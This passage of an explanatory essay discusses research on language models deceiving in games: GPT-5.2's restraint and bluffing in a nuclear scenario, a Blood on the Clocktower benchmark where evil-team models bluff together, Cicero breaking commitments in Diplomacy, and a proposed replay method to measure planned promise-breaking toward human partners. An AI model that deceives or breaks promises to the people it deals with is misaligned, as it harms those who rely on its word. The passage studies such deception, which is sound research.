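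The nuclear setting may matter too. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from training that rewards models for avoiding harm. If so, the model might be less restrained about a move in Diplomacy, such as sending a fleet into the English Channel. The prompts also gave the leaders personalities and described one as unpredictable, so some of the bluffing may have been role-play.

### From model opponents to human partners

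Games between models can show how well models deceive each other. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) had them play Blood on the Clocktower, in which a secret evil team tries to kill off a good team before the good team finds and executes the evil leader. He reports that models on the evil team bluff together inventively, and that good teams can expose the bluffs by reasoning together. But players don't choose their teams, and the evil players know who their partners are. A Diplomacy player has to decide whether to stay loyal to an ally without knowing whether the ally will do the same.

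It's harder to learn from such games whether people would trust a model. Most of the promises in the Diplomacy tests went to small models that, as the fake command showed, were easy to mislead in ways that people aren't. And in the audit of Cicero, people doubted its messages about twice as often as one another's, although it broke fewer commitments per message.

Experiments with people are slow. According to USC Viterbi, the 24 games in that audit took 200 hours of play. With the Diplomacy framework, researchers can replay a single turn 120 times for less than $10. They could measure a model's reliability towards a human partner by fixing a conversation in which France agrees to a person's request to stay out of the Channel. They would then make Brest or London easier to attack from one replay to the next. Comparing France's orders with its notes would show how often it planned to break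 its promise and how often it broke it without planning to.

The replays wouldn't show what the person playing England would do. A regular opponent might learn that a certain model rarely gives the support it promises but usually stays out of the Channel when it says it will, and so believe only its promises about the Channel. To test whether people learn this, researchers would need to have them play the same model repeatedly and write down which of its promises they believe before each set of orders.
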